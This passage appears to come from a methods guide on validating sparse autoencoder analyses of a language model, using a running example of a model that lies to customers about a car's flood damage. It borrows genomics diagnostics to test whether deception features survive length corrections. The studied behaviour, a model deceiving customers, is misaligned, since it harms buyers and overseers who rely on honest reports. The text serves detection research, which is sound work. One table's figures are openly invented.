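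If she tests 16,384 features at a p-value threshold of 0.01, she should expect about 164 to pass by chance. A result of 2,000 would mean that length still affects many features. After whitening, this isn't necessarily a failure, because whitening keeps length information on purpose. She then needs to check whether the features on her deception list also separate long from short honest transcripts. The quiz transcripts provide a similar check, since a deception feature should mostly stay inactive on them.

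She should average each feature over a transcript before testing, because treating a transcript's tokens as independent would make the p-values far too small.

Held-out data also reveal errors in the whitening map that don't show up in the transcripts used to fit it. If the variance of whitened activations on new honest transcripts ranges from 0.5 to 2 across directions, instead of staying near 1, the sample used to fit the map was too small.

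### A signal that must survive

A correction that deleted everything would pass the test above, so the researcher also needs a signal she knows is there. She can plant one by picking a direction $v$ and a strength $a$, then replacing $x$ with $x + a\,v$ in a random half of the honest transcripts. She then checks whether her analysis can tell the two halves apart.

A random $v$ is nearly perpendicular to anything she projects out, so it would survive almost any correction. The real direction for deception might lie close to a removed direction and lose most of its length, so it is better to plant a direction for a related concept, such as the difference between true and false statements, estimated from other texts.

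The planted signal should also be as rare as the real one. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some common and others very rare. All four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were common ones. Recovering a signal planted in half of the transcripts would therefore be weak evidence that the method can find lies that occur once in a thousand. To test the dictionary, she has to plant the signal before training the SAE. She also needs a second SAE trained without the correction, because otherwise she might blame the reference for something that the SAE would have missed anyway.

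Testing on lies that the researcher can identify is more realistic. For example, the model might play a party game with a secret role, so that the researcher knows which of its statements are false. But such lies may be unusually easy to detect. Peixoto and colleagues point out a similar bias in their mouse study, where the previously validated genes tended to be those with large changes.

She should also try logistic regression directly on the corrected activations. If it detects the lies but no SAE feature does, the reference has preserved the signal and the SAE has probably missed it. SAEs miss signals often enough to make this check worthwhile. Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on SAE features with ordinary probes on 113 classification tasks and found no consistent advantage for the SAE probes. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99,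 but only 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French. A deception feature that works only on car sales in English would have the same weakness.

### Agreement between replicates

For the next test, the researcher rewrites each transcript with different cars, more small talk and another layout, while leaving the lie or the true statement in place. A good correction should bring these versions closer together without bringing deceptive and honest transcripts together. She can measure both at once:

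$$R = \frac{\text{average distance between versions of the same transcript}}{\text{average distance between deceptive and honest transcripts}}.$$

$R$ should fall after the correction. If both distances shrink by the same factor, $R$ stays the same and the correction has not helped. If the distance between deceptive and honest transcripts shrinks by a larger factor than the distance between versions, $R$ rises, which is a sign of overcorrection.

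### A sweep over the number of directions

When she projects out directions, she has to decide how many. Peixoto and colleagues recommend adding one unwanted factor at a time and checking diagnostic plots after each. For the car scenarios, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Directions removed | Accuracy at guessing long or short | AUC for known lies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 0.81 |
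| 1 | 74% | 0.86 |
| 3 | 54% | 0.88 |
| 10 | 52% | 0.87 |
| 30 | 51% | 0.69 |

Three directions are enough here. With three removed, accuracy at predicting length is already close to the chance level of 50%. Removing more gains almost nothing, and somewhere after ten the correction starts to destroy the signal. If both columns had fallen together from the start, deception and length would be entangled in this reference, no number of directions would be right, and she would have to write better-matched transcripts. A deception feature that appears with three directions removed but not with two or four deserves suspicion.

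### A second reference

The last test repeats the analysis with a reference that someone else built from different material, such as honest conversations between doctors and patients. If a feature appears with only one reference, it may depend on a quirk of that reference. In genomics, Peixoto and colleagues compared their results with measurements from an older technology and found that agreement among the top-ranked genes roughly doubled after correction.

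The two references need to be independent enough not to share confounds. If the same model writes both sets of honest transcripts, both may reflect its tendencies, such as giving shorter answers when it is honest. Agreement between the references would then not rule out that shared confound as an explanation for the result.

Comparing the two references' effects on the readings is better than matching their main directions one by one. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, fitted PCA to several collections of text. Between most pairs of collections, few or no principal components matched closely, and the highest share was 15%. They compared all the components, including thousands of weak ones, so the few strongest may match much better.

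### Diagnostic plots from genomics

Geneticists have standard plots for some of these checks. The relative log expression (RLE) plot shows whether samples that should look alike still differ. Gandolfo and Speed (2018), in *RLE plots*, describe how to draw one:

1. For each gene, find the median of its log expression across all samples.
2. Subtract this median from the gene's value in every sample.
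3. For each sample, draw a box plot of the resulting differences over all genes.

If most genes are unaffected by the factor of interest, every box should be centered near zero and have about the same width. In data from 27 brain samples, the boxes varied in both center and width. Two of the samples came from the same brain region of the same person but from different laboratories, so the large difference between them had to be unwanted variation.

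The same plot works for activations, with one box per transcript and a point for each entry, but the nuisance shows up differently. Suppose transcript $i$ has length $\ell_i$, and $u_j$ is the effect of length on entry $j$. After subtracting the medians, the entry is roughly

$$(\ell_i - \ell_{\text{median}})\,u_j + \text{noise}.$$

Length raises some entries and lowers others, so it may widen a transcript's box while leaving it centered on zero. The researcher should therefore look for wide boxes among both the longest and the shortest transcripts. Some entries also vary far more than others, so it helps to divide each entry by its typical spread before drawing the boxes.

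With hundreds of transcripts, numbers are easier to compare than boxes. *Removing unwanted variation from large-scale RNA sequencing data with PRPS* checks whether the medians of the boxes are associated with known sources of unwanted variation. *Assessing and removing the effect of unwanted technical variations in microbiome data* combines the variance of the medians and the variance of the box widths into one score,

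$$\Omega = -\log(V_{\text{median}} + V_{\text{width}}),$$

where higher is better. A correction that set every activation to zero would get an infinitely good score. Gandolfo and Speed give the same warning about the plots: a bad one is strong evidence that a correction failed, but a good one is only weak evidence that it succeeded. They made the plot for the brain samples look nearly ideal by stripping out the largest effects one after another, and think that this probably removed much of the real signal too.

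A p-value histogram can reveal nuisance variation in a comparison. The analyst tests every gene for a difference between two groups and plots all the p-values. A gene with no difference is equally likely to have any p-value from 0 to 1, so the histogram should be flat except for a peak near zero from the genes that really differ. In the mouse study, the histogram was far from this shape after standard normalization, but it had the expected shape after Peixoto and colleagues removed the unwanted factors.

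The p-value histogram is harder to interpret for SAE features because they are correlated and many are zero on nearly every transcript, which produces clumps of identical p-values. To see how the histogram would look if the groups didn't differ, the researcher can randomly swap the "deceptive" and "honest" labels within pairs and plot it again. If the real histogram has far more p-values of 0.2 or 0.3 than the shuffled histograms, some widespread difference between the groups probably remains.

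### Two scores instead of one

Single-cell researchers score how well a method removes batch effects separately from how well it preserves biological variation. *Benchmarking atlas-level data integration in single-cell genomics* used 14 such measures to compare 16 methods on 13 tasks. According to *Batch correction of single-cell sequencing data via an autoencoder architecture*, cells from different batches should mix after correction, while cells of different types should stay apart.

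Combining the two scores can be misleading. *A harmonized single-cell RNA-seq atlas of human localized and metastatic prostate cancers* plots them against each other but also ranks methods by a weighted total, with 0.4 for batch correction and 0.6 for biology. It rescales each measure so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1. If doing nothing were one of the methods, it might score 0 for correction and 1 for biology, for a total of 0.6, while a method that scored 0.5 on both would total only 0.5. The rescaling also makes each method's score depend on which other methods are compared.

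For the car scenarios, the two scores can be the accuracy at guessing length and the AUC for known lies. She can plot one point for each reference and require both scores to meet minimums chosen in advance.

### Comparing dictionaries from different references

The tests so far show whether a reference is good enough. To find out whether the choice between two references changes the dictionary, the researcher has to match the features of one SAE with those of another.

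Features have to be in the same coordinates before they can be compared. Centering activations or projecting out directions doesn't change the coordinates, but if an SAE was trained on activations whitened by $W$, each of its feature directions $f$ has to be mapped back to $W^{-1}f$. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, similarly fold the mean and scale of the training data back into the SAE's weights before they compare features.

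The usual next step is the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the highest total cosine similarity:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_j \frac{f_j \cdot g_{\pi(j)}}{\|f_j\|\,\|g_{\pi(j)}\|}.$$

Researchers commonly count a pair as a match if its cosine is at least 0.7.

Mapping back is necessary, but it can make different features look the same. Suppose that length has variance 100 in the reference and deception has variance 1. In whitened coordinates, the features $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are perpendicular. Mapping back multiplies the length entry by 10 and gives $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$, which have a cosine of 0.98. The two features have opposite signs on deception, but matching by cosine would treat them as one. Checking whether matched features are also active on the same texts can help catch this error. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg match features by cosine and by the correlation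 of their strengths, which doesn't depend on the coordinates.

Projecting out a direction creates the opposite problem, because a feature can fail to match its own projected version. If the feature lies at an angle $\theta$ to the removed direction, the cosine similarity between the two versions is $\sin\theta$. At 40° this is 0.64, too low to count as a match. Applying the same projection to both dictionaries before comparing them avoids this.

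*PhysSAE* compares its matching scores with those of two random dictionaries of the same size. For whitened SAEs, the random directions should also be mapped back through $W^{-1}$. If a single component holds nearly all the variance, even random features will match almost perfectly after this mapping, so the cosines are uninformative until that component is removed.

### Random seeds as the noise floor

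A difference between references matters only if it is larger than the difference between random seeds. Paulo and Belrose found that only 42% of features matched between two SAEs with 32,768 features trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, compared with 30% for a large SAE on Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine such SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the others. They required both the encoder and decoder directions to match, which is stricter than comparing decoders alone.

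Results from later studies vary more. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2. On average, a feature had a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about a tenth in at most 5%. Small dictionaries can be very stable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used SAEs with 15 features on a reasoning model and found that 93% matched between seeds. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reported the average cosine similarity of all matched pairs instead of the share of features that matched, and reached 0.80 with TopK SAEs on language models.

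| Work | SAE | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | 131,000 features, Llama 3 8B | 30% match |
| Paulo and Belrose | 32,768 features, Pythia-160M | 42% match |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 16,384 features, GPT-2 | 75% reappear on average |
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | 15 features, reasoning model | 93% match |

The type of SAE also matters, though the evidence conflicts. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty more stable than TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same, but their ReLU SAEs explained less variance. On artificial data, Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs recovered the true directions much better (0.97 against 0.63). But their TopK SAEs were given the exact number of directions active in each input, which nobody knows for a real model.

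No published figure can therefore serve as the noise floor for the deception study. The researcher has to train several SAEs with each reference, then compare the match rate between seeds with the match rate between references. If 60% of features match between seeds with the same reference and 58% match between references, the choice of reference hardly affects the dictionary as a whole. If only 35% match between references, the choice clearly affects it.

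Three seeds per reference are slightly too few for a statistical test. There are only ten ways to split six SAEs into two groups of three, so even the clearest possible result would occur by chance one time in ten. With four seeds per reference there are 35 ways, which lowers that chance to about 3%. The seeds should also differ between the two references. According to Paulo and Belrose, Google DeepMind started all its Gemma Scope SAEs from the same seed, which may explain why another team found so many matching features across layers.

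A feature with no match in the other dictionary may still be equivalent to a combination of features there. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features span much the same subspace in every run, even though the individual directions change. They reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 true features shared a plane, and SAEs with different seeds divided up the plane differently. If the deception features differ between two references, she should check whether a few features in one dictionary can reconstruct a feature in the other. Unstable features also tend to matter less for the model's predictions and to respond to superficial patterns such as parts of words.

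Some features persist even when the training data changes a lot. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found that 26–59% of features matched between SAEs trained on different collections of text, and that common features were more likely to match. Finding a deception feature in all four runs with one reference and in none with the other is much more useful than finding a low overall match rate. It shows that this feature depends on the reference, though not which reference is right.

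### Why a good explanation is not enough

Researchers often judge features with automated interpretability scores. One language model describes a feature from texts that activate it, and a model then uses the description to predict where else the feature is active. The reference with the highest score is not necessarily the best choice.

A high automated interpretability score doesn't by itself show that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found something the model learned in training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the trained weights of Pythia models, which had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers of the same mean and variance. SAEs trained on these randomized models often had scores similar to those of SAEs trained on the original models, and for the largest model the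 curves overlapped. When they instead fed the trained model random noise in place of each token, the score fell to about chance.

The random models' features were probably simple. Most were active on one or a few tokens, whereas in later layers the trained models' features responded to a wider range of tokens. A feature for the word "damage" is easy to describe and predict, even if the model has learned nothing about damage.

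Korznikov and colleagues found much the same when they randomized the SAE instead of the model. They kept each feature's direction close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, and the SAE scored 0.88 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal training.

A random model is a useful control for the deception study. The researcher runs the same transcripts through it, computes a new mean and covariance from the honest ones, and repeats the analysis. If the random model also yields a feature that separates deceptive from honest transcripts, the two sets probably differ in some superficial way, like the periods and spaces in the AI-writing dataset.

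Agreement between seeds detects a randomized model better than interpretability scores do. Gerasimov and colleagues found that when they randomized GPT-2, most stable features disappeared, while interpretability scores could stay high. But stability can't validate a reference distribution either. If the deceptive transcripts are longer than the honest ones, a length feature may appear in every run and separate the two groups each time.

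### What causal tests can add

Causal tests change a model's activations and measure the effect on its behavior. They provide evidence that statistics of the activations can't, but a good score on a causal benchmark isn't enough to validate a dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs by swapping some of the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". After the swap, the model should place the city in Japan but still say that its people speak French. SAEs with nearly random directions scored 0.73, and normally trained ones scored 0.72. Each SAE had more than 73,000 features, and the test trains a mask to choose which ones to swap, so even random directions may offer enough combinations for a good edit.

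A more direct test concerns what the reference removed. Let $v$ be the average difference between deceptive and honest activations, and let the columns of $U$ be the directions that the researcher projected out. She can split the difference into

$$v_{\text{removed}} = UU^\top v, \qquad v_{\text{kept}} = v - UU^\top v,$$

scale both parts to the same length and add each in turn while the model answers customers. Random vectors of that length show how much any disturbance would change the answers. If $v_{\text{removed}}$ makes the model lie more often and random vectors don't, the correction has probably removed some of the signal.

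A null result is weaker evidence, because two changes may only have an effect together, as in Tuomi's hot-dog experiment.

A causal effect also doesn't prove that $v_{\text{kept}}$ represents deception. A length direction could shorten the answers enough to leave out the flood damage, and a direction that confuses the model would also produce false statements. She should check that the model still answers ordinary factual questions correctly, and that it still describes the car accurately when it has no incentive to lie.
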